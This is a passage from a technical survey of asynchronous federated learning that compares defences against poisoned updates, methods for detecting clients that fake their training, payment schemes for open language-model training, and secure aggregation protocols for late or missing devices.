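A percentile cutoff also rejects honest updates. About a fifth of past ratios are above the 80th percentile, so if every client is honest and the ratios don't change much over time, the server will reject about a fifth of new updates. It may repeatedly reject updates from the same clients if their data make their updates change quickly.

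### Estimating the updates of absent clients

SecureAFL doesn't apply an accepted update directly. It first estimates what every other client would have sent from the current model. If client $k$ last sent $g_k^v$ after training on $w^v$, its estimated update is

$$\hat g_k^t = g_k^v + H_k(w^t - w^v),$$

where $H_k$ describes how the client's updates change as the model moves. Computing $H_k$ exactly would be too expensive, so the server approximates its effect from recent changes in the model and in the client's updates. The experiments used the last three changes.

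Suppose the straggler computed its last update, (−3, 0), when the model was at (6, 0), and the model is now at (2, 0). The first component of its update changes by −0.5 for each unit the model moves in that coordinate. The estimate for that component is $-3 - 0.5 \times (2-6) = -1$, exactly what the straggler would send from the current model.

The server then takes the coordinate-wise median of the received update and all the estimates. If the filter rejected the update, the server uses only the estimates. The estimates for a consistently malicious client will usually be malicious too, so the method still needs an honest majority. But as with stored momentum, this majority is among all clients, not just those that have recently replied.

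Real estimates were far less accurate than in the example. On Fashion-MNIST, their average error was 81% of the true update's length early in training and 59% near the end. An estimate of zero would have an error of 100%. The estimates still helped, as tests that removed parts of the method show. The table gives classification error rates on Fashion-MNIST, where random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows how SecureAFL works.

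| Version | No attack | Reversed updates | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SecureAFL | 12% | 13% | 18% |
| Mean instead of median | 12% | 15% | 35% |
| Filter but no estimates | 17% | 20% | 90% |
| Estimates but no filter | 16% | 19% | 90% |
| Estimates only, ignoring new updates | 41% | 66% | 63% |

Undefended training had a 41% error rate with reversed updates, and the filter alone halved this. The ratio doesn't explain this reduction, because a client that always reverses its updates has the same ratio as an honest one. The adaptive attack defeated the filter and the estimates when each was used alone.

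The method needs clients that return often. In the Fashion-MNIST test, the server picked one of 50 clients at random in each of 20,000 rounds, so a typical client sent about 400 updates. Like other methods that store updates for every client, this one doesn't suit a large population of phones.

*Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (Paul, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR-SIGN, a newer design that uses a client's past replies to limit its influence without deciding whether it is malicious. Each client estimates how steeply the loss rises or falls in certain directions, and the server keeps a running average of that client's estimates. When a client replies, the server takes a step of fixed length whose direction depends only on the sign of that client's average, so an estimate of a million counts no more than an estimate of one. If 24 of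 100 clients are malicious, all the honest ones agree, and all clients reply equally often, steps in the honest direction outnumber those against it by 76 to 24 over many replies.

FAR-SIGN needs neither trusted data nor a buffer. In a digit-recognition test with 24% malicious clients, it reached 80% accuracy in 11 to 37 seconds, depending on the attack, while the fastest robust aggregation method took 223 to 420 seconds. Its final accuracy was 89.6% without an attack and 89.0% when malicious clients sent constant values. However, the clients' data had nearly the same distribution. When honest clients' updates differ in sign, counting signs can favour the direction of many small updates over that of a few large ones.

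### SecureAFL against seven other methods

Of the methods described here, *SecureAFL* was tested most broadly, against seven other methods on five datasets and under ten attacks. Four of the datasets are for image classification, and the fifth, Udacity, is for predicting steering angles from driving images. Twenty percent of the clients were malicious. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, and its last column gives the highest success rate among five attacks that plant a hidden trigger. AsyncSGD has no defence, and AsyncDefender weights updates by how well their direction matches the global model.

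| Method | No attack | Random noise | Min-Max attack | Adaptive attack | Highest trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsyncSGD | 22% | 80% | 84% | 86% | 100% |
| Kardam | 25% | 45% | 82% | 87% | 100% |
| BASGD | 29% | 81% | 88% | 89% | 100% |
| Sageflow | 28% | 83% | 85% | 81% | 100% |
| Zeno++ | 23% | 33% | 34% | 32% | 54% |
| AFLGuard | 25% | 37% | 39% | 37% | 32% |
| AsyncDefender | 26% | 49% | 55% | 66% | 44% |
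| SecureAFL | 23% | 30% | 32% | 35% | 10% |

The Min-Max attack keeps malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones. SecureAFL did better than the other methods against most attacks, and its biggest advantage was against hidden triggers. Zeno++ had a slightly lower error rate under the adaptive attack, but it used clean data that SecureAFL doesn't need.

When nobody attacked, SecureAFL raised error little or not at all. Its error rate equalled that of undefended training on Fashion-MNIST (12%) and CIFAR-100 (43%), was one percentage point higher on CIFAR-10, and was three points lower on Tiny-ImageNet (58% versus 61%). On the driving data, both had an error of 0.17 without an attack, and SecureAFL's error was at most 0.18 under attack. Other defences raised the error rate more. On Fashion-MNIST, Kardam and Zeno++ each added five points, AFLGuard ten and AsyncDefender twelve.

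SecureAFL's advantage was smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, which the researchers divided among only ten clients. AFLGuard and Zeno++ also kept the success rate of hidden triggers to 5% or less there, and their error rates were close to SecureAFL's.

The paper's overview of existing methods also mistakenly lists PoiSAFL, the attack by Pang and colleagues, as a defence for semi-asynchronous training.

### What the convergence theorems assume

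The theorems for these methods make different assumptions, and not all of them promise that training will converge.

| Method | Delay | Differences between clients' data | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sageflow | No fixed limit, but old models add error | Honest gradients stay within a fixed distance of the overall gradient on average | No fixed limit, but those that pass the checks add error |
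| AsyncFilter | No stated limit | Small compared with the average gradient | Only one simple attack, reversed updates |
| SecureAFL | Never above a fixed maximum | Limited on average | Fewer than half of the other $n-1$ clients' number |
| FAR-SIGN | No fixed maximum, but very long delays must be rare | None, because all honest clients share one objective | Under half, if clients report on every parameter |

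SecureAFL's guarantee is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla F(w^t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{4(F(w^0)-F^*)}{\eta T} + 4C\left(\zeta^2 + \varepsilon^2 + \sigma^2 + L^2\eta^2\tau_{\max}^2G^2\right),$$

where $F$ is the honest clients' average loss, $F^*$ its lowest possible value and $C$ a constant. Only the first term shrinks with longer training. The others come from differences in data ($\zeta$), errors in the estimates ($\varepsilon$), training noise ($\sigma$) and staleness. Smaller steps reduce the staleness term but not the rest, so the model may stop improving some way from a good solution. Paul and colleagues make a similar criticism of Kardam, whose guarantee covers only convergence to the neighbourhood of a stationary point.

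The SecureAFL theorem also assumes a limit on the average size of every update that enters the median. The ratio test can't enforce this limit, because a client that always sends the same enormous update has a ratio of 0. The server would need a separate limit on update size.

AsyncFilter's theorem shows that a client that reverses its updates has, on average, a higher suspicion score than an honest one. It does not address convergence. The proof requires each honest client's gradient to differ from the average by no more than a fixed multiple of the average gradient's size. When training reaches the best overall model, the average gradient is zero, so every honest client's gradient would have to be zero too. This happens only if the same model suits all of them, which is unlikely when their data differ.

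Sageflow's theorem covers only strongly convex losses, which excludes most neural networks. Its final error depends on how many malicious models pass the entropy and loss checks, so the theorem is useful only if those checks work. *FedHAN* claims convergence even with unlimited staleness, whereas SecureAFL has a fixed maximum.

### Why the published tests are hard to compare

The same defence can perform very differently in different papers. The table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracy reported in two earlier papers with the accuracy under reversed updates reported in *SecureAFL*.

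| Defence | Tested by | Accuracy in that test | Accuracy in *SecureAFL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kardam | *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* | 10.1% | 67% |
| BASGD | *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* | 39.3% | 58% |
| Zeno++ | Park and colleagues | 9.2% | 67% |
| Sageflow | Park and colleagues | 63.8% | 42% |

Park and colleagues found Sageflow far better than Zeno++, but *SecureAFL* found the opposite, partly because the attacks differed. In Park and colleagues' test, malicious clients reversed and shrank their whole models. In *SecureAFL* they only reversed their updates, and in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* they also multiplied them by ten.

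The defences may have differed too. Park and colleagues describe a version of Zeno++ that checks whether a client's model raises the loss on public data, while *SecureAFL* describes one that checks the update's direction. Sageflow had 1,000 public images in its own CIFAR-10 test but only 100 in *SecureAFL*. It also usually judges groups of models, but the server in *SecureAFL* received one update at a time, and Sageflow's loss weighting has no effect on a group of one.

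Researchers also choose the settings for their own method and often have to reimplement the methods they compare it with. The Catalyst paper reimplemented the defences it compared, and it configured Catalyst and BASGD with the true number of malicious clients, which a real server would have to guess.

The simulated delays also differed from those of real stragglers. *SecureAFL* and Park and colleagues drew delays at random, so no client was always slow. In the Catalyst test, training times averaged 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 20, so they varied much less than the hundredfold differences Meta measured on phones. Kang and Li simulated a few very slow clients, but assigned data without regard to speed and reported only overall accuracy. A filter that always rejected the slow clinic with the rare disease could therefore have done well in all these tests.

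## Free-riding by absent and late clients

A client can cheat without poisoning the model. It can skip the training, send back something that looks like an update, and still receive the finished model or a payment. Such a client may be harder to detect when the server tolerates missing and late work.

*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the problem to this field. It defines a free-rider as a client that fakes its update and pretends the update came from training on local data. A client may do this because it has no suitable data, worries about privacy, or wants to save computing power. *PASS* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "anonymous" free-riders, which have no data to train on, from "selfish" ones, which have data but hold it back. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura,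 2026) notes that an organisation may train honestly at first and stop when its budget or priorities change. A contract that requires training doesn't prove that any took place.

### What counts as free-riding

By this definition, a free-rider does no new training and claims that it did.

| Client | Does it train? | What does it claim? | Free-rider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow client | Yes, but it replies late | The work it did | No |
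| Client that drops out | It doesn't finish | Nothing | No |
| Client that does less local work | Yes, but less than others | The work it did | No |
| Client that fakes its update | No | That it trained | Yes |

Poisoning differs in its aim, since a free-rider usually wants the model to be as good as possible.

A phone that trains once a month isn't a free-rider, even if its owner uses the model every day. It does real training when it takes part and reports no work for the rest of the month. If the operator pays every registered phone the same monthly fee, the payment may be unfair, but it isn't based on a false report of work.

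A firm that resends last month's update is a harder case, because that update did come from real training. If the firm presents it as new work, it is free-riding this month, whether or not the old update still helps the model. ACE deliberately reuses clients' old gradients, but its server knows how old they are. A software fault could also make an honest firm resend an old file, so an operator should investigate before punishing it.

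The line between free-riding and legitimately doing less work is also unclear. FedProx lets slow devices train for less time, and a client could abuse this by processing a single batch. An operator that pays for training therefore has to state how much training it expects.

### Returned models, noise and imitation

The simplest free-rider returns the model it received unchanged. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, call this plain free-riding. The server can easily detect it by comparing the reply with the model it sent. A disguised free-rider adds random noise to that model so that the reply looks like the result of training on small batches.

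Lin and colleagues also describe free-riders that imitate past changes in the shared model. The change in each round reflects the average of all clients' updates, so it resembles real training. If several free-riders copy the same change without adding noise, their updates will be identical and easy to spot.

### Convergence with free-riders

Fraboni and colleagues ask whether federated averaging still reaches the model that the honest clients would have reached alone. Let free-riders hold a share $s$ of the total weight. Suppose honest training multiplies the distance from the best value of a parameter by $\eta < 1$ each round. Plain free-riders leave that distance unchanged, so after averaging, the remaining error is

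$$e^{t+1} = \big((1-s)\,\eta + s\big)\,e^t.$$

The error still shrinks towards zero as long as someone trains, but more slowly. The table uses $\eta = 0.5$.

| Free-riders' share of the weight | Error left after one round | Rounds until the error is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 7 |
| 20% | 60% | 10 |
| 50% | 75% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 90 |

Their theorem assumes that all clients take part in every round, that each honest client's loss is roughly quadratic around its own best model, that the noise in honest training has constant variance, and that federated averaging converges on average without free-riders. Under these conditions, the expected difference between the models trained with and without free-riders tends to zero. Disguised free-riders don't change this, but their noise makes the model vary more. If both their noise and the honest clients' noise fade to zero, that variation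 disappears too.

In their formula, random variation also increases with the amount of data that plain free-riders claim to hold. The recursion above suggests that the model itself varies less as that amount grows, because each new model is partly a copy of the last one, which dampens noise. In their experiments, too, free-riders made the loss spikes smaller.

These experiments used five honest clients and added one, five or 45 free-riders, each claiming an average amount of data. When the model was trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, its final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between honest training runs. With five free-riders, the loss fell slightly more slowly. With 45, the loss didn't converge in the available rounds, but accuracy was similar because the model had reached that level early in training.

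Sampled and asynchronous training both break the condition that every client takes part in every round. In asynchronous training, a returned model may also be out of date, which changes the harm it does.

### How much harm a free-rider does

Suppose 100 clients have equal weight and 20 return the model unchanged. If the honest clients raise a parameter from 2.0 to 3.0, the average is 2.8, so the step shrinks to 80% of its normal length. If the server instead weights clients by the number of examples they report, the same 20 could each claim four times as much data as an honest client. They would then hold half the total weight, and the step would shrink to 50%. Nakamura uses equal weights because the server can't easily check such claims.

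Robust aggregation rules don't necessarily help. If all 80 honest updates are positive, adding 20 zeros moves the median from the middle of the honest values to about their 38th percentile. Krum can do worse, because it may select a zero update and leave the model unchanged. Suppose honest updates have mean $\mu$ and total variance $v$. The average squared distance is $2v$ between two honest updates and $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + v$ between a zero update and an honest one. If $v$ is larger than $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, which is more likely when clients' data differ, the zero update is closer on average to the honest updates than they are to one another.

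FedAsync mixes whole models, so a free-rider that returns its old copy unchanged pulls the shared model back. Suppose a parameter was 1.0 when the free-rider downloaded the model and is now 2.0. With a weight of 0.3, the new value is $0.7 \times 2.0 + 0.3 \times 1.0 = 1.7$. In the earlier example, an honest client with the same delay left the value at 1.85, so the free-rider sets the parameter back twice as far, by 0.3 instead of 0.15.

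Discounting stale models doesn't always limit how much progress an old copy undoes, because the global model has usually moved further from an older copy. If the global model moves steadily and $a = 0.6$, then under the polynomial discount with exponent 0.5, a copy three versions old undoes 0.9 versions' worth of progress, and a copy 15 versions old undoes 2.25. The hinge discount used earlier would reduce the loss from the 15-version-old copy to about 0.08 versions.

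FedBuff adds updates to the model, so a free-rider that reports no change only makes the step smaller. If two of the ten updates in a buffer are zero, the step shrinks to 80% of its size, however old those updates are. Progress per hour may fall by less, because free-riders that reply immediately also fill buffers faster, and each honest update still adds a tenth of itself to the model. But the model version then changes more often, which makes honest updates staler. In the earlier system with 100 clients, where ten are four times as fast as the rest, an honest update is about 13 versions old instead of 10, and the polynomial discount lowers its weight by about 11%.

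Fast free-riders can do more harm to the budget. If the operator paid a fixed amount per update, those ten clients would collect 31% of the money.

### Why tolerance makes free-riding easier to excuse

The server has to infer whether a client trained from what it sends and when. In a system that tolerates absence and delay, honest clients can look much like free-riders. For example, a phone that misses nine rounds out of ten leaves a short record, and so does a firm that rarely participates because it wants to avoid scrutiny.

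Late updates also make imitation harder to detect. In a synchronous round, an imitation of the last global change is one round out of date, while every honest update starts from the current model. In asynchronous training, many honest updates are out of date too. They reflect the direction in which the model was moving when those clients downloaded it, which is the direction the imitator copies.

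A server that penalises short records or old-looking updates will therefore penalise some of the stragglers it was meant to keep. If it makes allowances for stragglers, it will also excuse some free-riders. Exact copies are an exception, because a server that records which version of the model it sent can recognise that version however late it comes back. The server can also accept a doubtful update without paying the client for it.

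The evidence for this argument is thin. Lin, Fraboni, Chen, Wang, Nakamura and their colleagues all tested synchronous training, so their results don't show whether delay hides free-riders from an asynchronous server.

Lin and colleagues tested sampled participation, in which each client joins only some rounds, and found that imitation became easier to detect. Twenty of their 100 clients were free-riders. Because a free-rider received global models several rounds apart, the difference between those models was much larger than an honest update. Two detectors identified every free-rider at all four points tested. But the free-riders apparently didn't correct for the missing rounds, and noise added to protect privacy could have made their updates look more unusual. The result shows that absence can deprive a free-rider of material to copy, but a more careful free-rider might be harder to catch.

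### Detecting free-riders

Most poisoning detectors look for updates far from the rest, so they can miss a free-rider whose update is near the centre. Lin and colleagues first tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs each update, and should produce large errors on unusual ones. In a test with 100 clients and one free-rider that sent small random values, the free-rider had the smallest error, probably because its values were easy to reproduce.

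A detector that also modelled the distribution of compressed updates caught this free-rider, but it missed an imitator early in training when the server took small steps. Adding the standard deviation of each update's values fixed this. But when there were 20 noisy imitators, no threshold separated all of them from the honest clients. These tests used only handwritten digits and a two-layer network.

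Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, look at how often a model's weights change during local training. Their method, WEF-Defense, works as follows:

1. After each local step, the client calculates the average size of the changes in the second-to-last layer.
2. It adds one to the count of every weight that changed by more than this average.
3. It sends the counts to the server with its model.
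4. The server compares clients' counts and gives suspected free-riders a separate model, built without honest clients' work.

If three weights change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the average change is 0.3 and only the third weight's count rises. Over ten steps, an honest client might end with counts of 2, 5 and 9. A free-rider that derives its counts from a single invented change would have only counts of 0 and 10.

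In a CIFAR-10 test with one imitating free-rider among ten clients, the best model the free-rider obtained had 86.5% accuracy without a defence and 9.4% with WEF-Defense. On a two-class income dataset, its best model still had 61.3% accuracy with the defence, compared with 78.9% without it. These accuracies don't show how often an honest client received the wrong model.

Absent clients could easily be among those misjudged. WEF-Defense adds up the counts over all rounds, so a client that took part in five of 50 rounds would have about a tenth of the usual total. The server could divide each client's total by the number of rounds it attended, but a device that completes fewer local steps would still have low counts.

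Adding up counts also helps clients that turn dishonest later. Nakamura had 30% of clients stop training after two honest rounds and imitate past changes. On handwritten digits, WEF-Defense's F1 score averaged only about 0.2, where 1 means catching every free-rider and accusing nobody else.

Nakamura's own method, S2-WEF, evaluates each round separately. The server uses the last two global models to calculate the counts an imitator would produce, then looks for clients whose counts match. It also compares clients with one another. With one free-rider among ten clients, the average F1 was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings.

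When nobody was free-riding, however, S2-WEF wrongly flagged 8.8% of honest clients on the income data and 9.7% on CIFAR-10, or nearly one client per round in a group of ten. The model lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy, because flagged clients missed only that round and still received the new model. If clients were paid only for rounds in which they weren't flagged, honest clients would lose nearly a tenth of their pay.

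The method would also need changes for late clients, because an asynchronous server would have to simulate imitations for each model version a client might have received. This would give honest clients more chances to match an imitation by accident.

### Paying for measured contribution

The server can reward useful updates without deciding who is dishonest. Chen and colleagues describe two methods that give better models to clients with higher scores. CFFL scores clients by testing their contributions on validation data, while RFFL scores them by how closely each client's gradient matches the direction of the combined gradient. However, RFFL's score favours clients that copy the combined direction, and it can penalise honest clients with unusual data.

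Measuring the reduction in loss has a related problem. In the earlier two-parameter example, the best model is (0, 0) and the current model is (2, 0). Let the loss be half the squared distance from the best model. The server can apply an update to the current model or to the model the client downloaded.

| Update | Loss reduction at the current model | Loss reduction at the client's starting model |
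|---|---|---|
| Honest, fresh: (−1, 0) from (2, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Honest, late: (−3, 0) from (6, 0) | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Imitation of the change from (8, 0) to (6, 0) | 2 | 10 |
| Last month's update again: (−4, 0) from (8, 0) | 0 | 24 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |

When the server scores updates at the current model, the imitator earns more than either honest client. If the server scores them at the starting model instead, the late client gets credit for its work, but the firm gets paid again for last month's update unless the server also checks for repeats. A contribution score can therefore reward a useful update without showing that any training took place.

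PASS has clients test one another's updates on their own data and removes clients whose updates score low. Wang and colleagues report that it caught every free-rider but had a false-positive rate of 20%. At that rate, it would remove about four of 20 honest clinics. The testing also adds work for slow clients, since each client must download and test everyone else's updates.

Wang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when there were no free-riders, but overall accuracy says little about clinics with rare cases.

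### Paid training of language models over the internet

Open training projects face a stronger version of this problem, because anyone can join and earn money. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a payment system that Templar AI used to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Participants, called peers, earned tokens on the Bittensor blockchain. A validator scores peer $p$'s update $\Delta_p$ by how much it reduces the loss on a small sample of data $D$:

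$$\text{score}_p = L(w, D) - L(w - \beta\Delta_p, D),$$

where $\beta$ is a small step size. These scores vary greatly from round to round, so Gauntlet uses them to rank peers and keeps a long-term rating for each.

The validator assigns each peer different data to check that peers do their own training. An update trained on the assigned data should reduce the loss more on that data than on other data, while a copied update should help about equally on both. The validator keeps a running average of these comparisons and multiplies it by the peer's rating to get a score. Pay grows with the square of the difference between the peer's score and the lowest score, which discourages people from splitting their computers among many weak accounts.

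Gauntlet's validator ignores updates that arrive outside a short window and multiplies a peer's running average by 0.75 each time it detects a missed deadline. Five detected misses in a row would reduce the average to 24% of its starting value. If the lowest score is zero and nothing else changes, the peer's pay would fall by about 94%, whether the peer was slow, offline or pretending to train.

In a simulation, a peer that paused for three rounds and then continued from its old model quickly lost rating, even though it was still training, while a peer that processed twice the usual amount of data gained rating. Lidin and colleagues had earlier let peers' models drift apart, but this made it hard for the validator to separate the effect of a peer's work on the loss from the effect of its different model. They concluded that keeping models synchronised was critical for comparing contributions.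 Their experience supports the concern about late clients, though they give no measurements from the earlier version.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Peers could join and leave freely, and the system kept slightly more active peers than it needed so that others could quickly replace those that dropped out. But each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which excluded slow devices. Participation also fell below what the training schedule required, so the developers extended the schedule.

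The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with 80.6% against 84.3%. Open, paid participation can therefore produce a competitive model, but these scores don't measure how many peers tried to free-ride or how many honest ones lost pay.

The check on assigned data is hard to apply to ordinary federated learning, where the server can't see the clients' data. The loss score could undervalue the slow clinic even when it replies on time, because a random test sample would contain so few of its rare cases that an improvement on them would barely change the score. The clinics could instead agree on a fixed payment for taking part and use scores only to decide whom to audit. That would protect the slow clinic's income, but any free-rider that escaped the audits would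 receive the same payment.

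## Secure aggregation when devices are late or missing

A server that sees a client's update may be able to infer things about the client's data, or even reconstruct some of it. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of many updates. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Marcedone, Kreuter and colleagues (2017) designed SecAgg, the protocol that later work usually takes as its starting point.

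### Masks that cancel

Suppose client A wants to send 12 and client B wants to send 30. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. A and B agree on a random number, say 57, that the server doesn't know. A adds this mask and sends 69. B subtracts it and sends 73, because 30 − 57 = −27, which equals 73 modulo 100. The server adds the two messages and gets 42, the correct sum. It learns nothing from either message alone, because the random mask makes every value from 0 to 99 equally likely.

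Updates contain many fractional numbers, so clients first round each number to a multiple of a fixed step size. Each pair of clients agrees on a short random seed, and both use the same pseudorandom generator to expand it into a mask as long as the update. Groups must have more than two clients, because in a group of only A and B, if B tells the server its update, the server can subtract it from the sum to get A's.

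If B disconnects before replying, the server is left with 69 and can't remove the mask.

### Recovering from a dropout

The repair relies on the remaining clients, so it takes at least three. So, He and colleagues (2021), in *LightSecAgg*, explain SecAgg with a three-client case like this one, to which the numbers here are an addition:

| Client | Update | Masks shared with the others | Message |
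|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +57, +20 | 89 |
| 2 | 30 | −57, +41 | 14 |
| 3 | 25 | −20, −41 | 64 |

The three messages add up to 67, as they should. If client 1 drops out, the other two messages add up to 78 instead of 55, and the server has to add back client 1's masks, 57 and 20.

To allow for this, before training, each client splits the secret key it uses to generate its masks into shares and gives one to each of the other clients. In Shamir's secret sharing, the secret is the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret, but any two points determine the line. When client 1 disappears, clients 2 and 3 send the server their shares of its key, and the server recomputes the two masks.

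This creates a problem if client 1 is only late. Once the server has the masks, it can subtract 77 from the late message, 89, and recover the update, 12. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and shares that mask's seed in the same way. For each client, the server may collect shares of either the key (if the client is missing) or the private seed (if its message arrived), but never both. The late message then stays hidden, but the server can't use it, so the straggler's work is lost.

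Dropouts also add a lot of computation for the server. With 1,000 clients and 100 dropouts, it has to regenerate 900 private masks and 90,000 pairwise ones, each as long as the model. With LightSecAgg, the server instead reconstructs only the combined mask of the clients that replied. In tests with up to 200 clients, Jinhyun So, Chaoyang He and colleagues found that LightSecAgg was 8.5 to 12.7 times as fast as SecAgg.

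Clients also have to be reachable more than once per round. According to *CLIP* (2025), these protocols exchange keys before training and collect key shares after the masked updates arrive. A slow phone can therefore drop out at several points in the round.

### Why masks from different rounds don't cancel

Each pair of clients agrees on a new seed for every round. In an asynchronous buffer, A may have started from version 3 of the model and B from version 5. If A adds the version-3 mask, 57, and B subtracts the version-5 mask, 20, the masks don't cancel and the server gets a sum of 79 instead of 42.

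Using the same mask for every version wouldn't be safe, because the server could subtract one of A's messages from another and learn how the updates differ. A also still wouldn't know whose updates will share its buffer. If B's update arrives one buffer later, neither sum is usable.

### PAPAYA's trusted hardware

Meta's PAPAYA system removes the dependence between clients. Each client shares a secret with an enclave, a protected area inside an Intel processor, and not with other clients. Huba and colleagues describe these steps:

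1. The client receives a signed statement from the enclave and checks that it is running the published code with the stated settings.
2. The client picks a random 16-byte seed and expands it into a mask. It sends the masked update to the ordinary server, along with the seed, which it encrypts so that only the enclave can read it.
3. The server adds the masked update to a running sum. The enclave expands the seed and adds the mask to its own running sum.
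4. Once the enclave has processed seeds from a minimum number of clients, it releases the combined mask and ignores further messages.
5. The server subtracts the combined mask and changes the model.

For example, A sends 12 + 57 = 69 and B sends 30 + 88 = 118, or 18 modulo 100. The server's sum is 87 and the enclave's is 45, so the difference is again 42. It doesn't matter which model versions A and B started from, or whether they were ever online at the same time.

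Sending seeds instead of complete updates greatly reduces the data moved into the enclave. Huba and colleagues estimate that moving 1,000 complete updates of 20 MB each would take about 6.5 seconds. A thousand seeds total only 16 kilobytes, although the enclave still has to expand each one.

Clients have to trust that Intel's hardware keeps the seeds secret and that someone has checked the published code. The minimum number of clients protects them only if enough of those clients are honest. The server relies on every client to send the right seed, because one wrong seed leaves a random mask in the whole sum.

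Huba and colleagues assume that nobody can forge the enclave's statement, alter its code or read its memory. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that works even if this assumption holds. An operator who can restore an earlier saved state to repeat the selection of clients can also repeat the aggregation with one client left out, then calculate that client's update from the two averages. If the average of 50 updates is 2.0 and the average without that client is 1.9, the client's update was $50 \times 2.0 - 49 \times 1.9 = 6.9$. Wu and colleagues list PAPAYA among the systems open to this attack. They say that a Google design prevents such replays by recording the enclave's states in an append-only ledger, but that its operator can still bias which clients take part.

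Secure aggregation is optional in PAPAYA, so the system's published training results don't by themselves show how the enclave performs at scale.

### BASecAgg and BASA, without trusted hardware

*Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Güler et al., 2022) extends LightSecAgg to buffered aggregation. In its protocol, BASecAgg, each client chooses its own mask and gives every other client a coded piece of it. When the buffer is full, the server announces whose updates it contains and which model version each update started from. Clients add up the matching pieces and return only the totals, from which the server decodes the sum of the masks.

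Suppose A's mask is 20 and B's is 50, and any two of three clients should be able to recover the sum of the masks. A picks a random number, 4, and computes 20 + 4 for the first client, 20 + 8 for the second and 20 + 12 for the third. B does the same with its own random number, 7.

| Client | Piece of A's mask | Piece of B's mask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 57 | 81 |
| 2 | 28 | 64 | 92 |
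| 3 | 32 | 71 | 103 |

The totals lie on a straight line. From 81 and 92, the server finds that it rises by 11 per client and starts at 70, which is the sum of the two masks. Any other pair of totals gives the same answer. A and B could have made their masks in different rounds, because adding the pieces works either way. (The real protocol uses arithmetic modulo a prime, so that a single piece reveals nothing.)

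The drawback is the added communication between clients. If up to $T$ clients may collude with the server and decoding needs $U$ totals, each piece is $1/(U-T)$ the length of an update. With 100 clients, $T = 50$ and $U = 70$, each client sends 99 pieces, totaling about five times the length of its update. At least 70 clients also have to be online whenever a buffer fills. These requirements may be practical for a group of hospitals, but not for millions of phones.

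Güler and colleagues tested BASecAgg on two image datasets with 100 simulated clients and a buffer of ten, and its accuracy was almost the same as FedBuff's. They compared accuracy per round, so the test doesn't show how long the exchange of pieces takes. They avoided trusted hardware partly because its small memory limits the buffer size. That objection applies to hardware that stores whole updates, but much less to PAPAYA's enclave, which needs only seeds and a running sum.

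Wang, Yang and Li (2024), in *Buffered Asynchronous Secure Aggregation for Cross-Device Federated Learning*, object that BASecAgg still requires clients to synchronise to recover the masks. Their protocol, BASA, ties masks to places in the buffer. The first client to arrive creates a mask seed for each later place and encrypts it so that only the client that gets that place can decrypt it. Each later client subtracts the masks that earlier clients made for it and adds masks for the places after it. When the buffer is full, all the masks cancel. Each client contacts the server only once, but a separate authority has to issue the keys for the places.

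| Protocol | What clients must trust | What the server must trust |
|---|---|---|
| PAPAYA | The enclave and its published code, and that enough other clients are honest | Every client sends the right seed |
| BASecAgg | The server follows the protocol, and at most $T$ clients collude with it | Enough clients stay online and return correct totals |
| BASA | The server follows the protocol, the key authority doesn't help it, and another client in the buffer is honest | Every client applies the right masks |

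### Filters need what secure aggregation hides

The defences against poisoning compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can therefore submit any parameters. If nine clients send 1 and a malicious one sends −100, the server receives only their sum, −91. It may detect that something is wrong, but it can't identify the malicious client or compute the median of the updates from their sum.

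If the server discards suspicious buffers, attackers could stop most of the training. When 10% of updates are malicious, about 65% of ten-update buffers contain at least one malicious update. Three approaches partly solve this problem.

**Checks inside trusted hardware.** In the version of FedBuff that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the enclave clips every update before adding it, shortening any that exceeds a length limit. If the limit is 1, nine honest clients send 0.5, and a malicious client sends −100, the average is −9.55 without clipping and 0.35 with it. Clipping also shortens a straggler's large update instead of rejecting it. In the earlier two-parameter example, the late update (−3, 0) would become (−1, 0), the same as a fresh one. But clipping doesn't restrict an update's direction, so four malicious clients among ten could each send −1 and turn the average negative if the other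 six send 0.5.

An enclave could also run a complete filter, but it would have the same difficulty as any server in telling late updates from malicious ones. PAPAYA's enclave can't run any filter because it never receives the updates. Huba and colleagues estimate that sending 100 updates of 20 MB into the enclave would take about 0.65 seconds. Updates 100 times as large would take over a minute.

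Some filters also weaken privacy. Krum returns one client's whole update, so an enclave reveals that update even when it works perfectly. Wu and colleagues show that an operator who can replay the aggregation could extract the other clients' updates one by one. They give a factorial upper bound on the number of trials, but their procedure excludes one client at a time, so 50 clients would need only about 1,200 trials.

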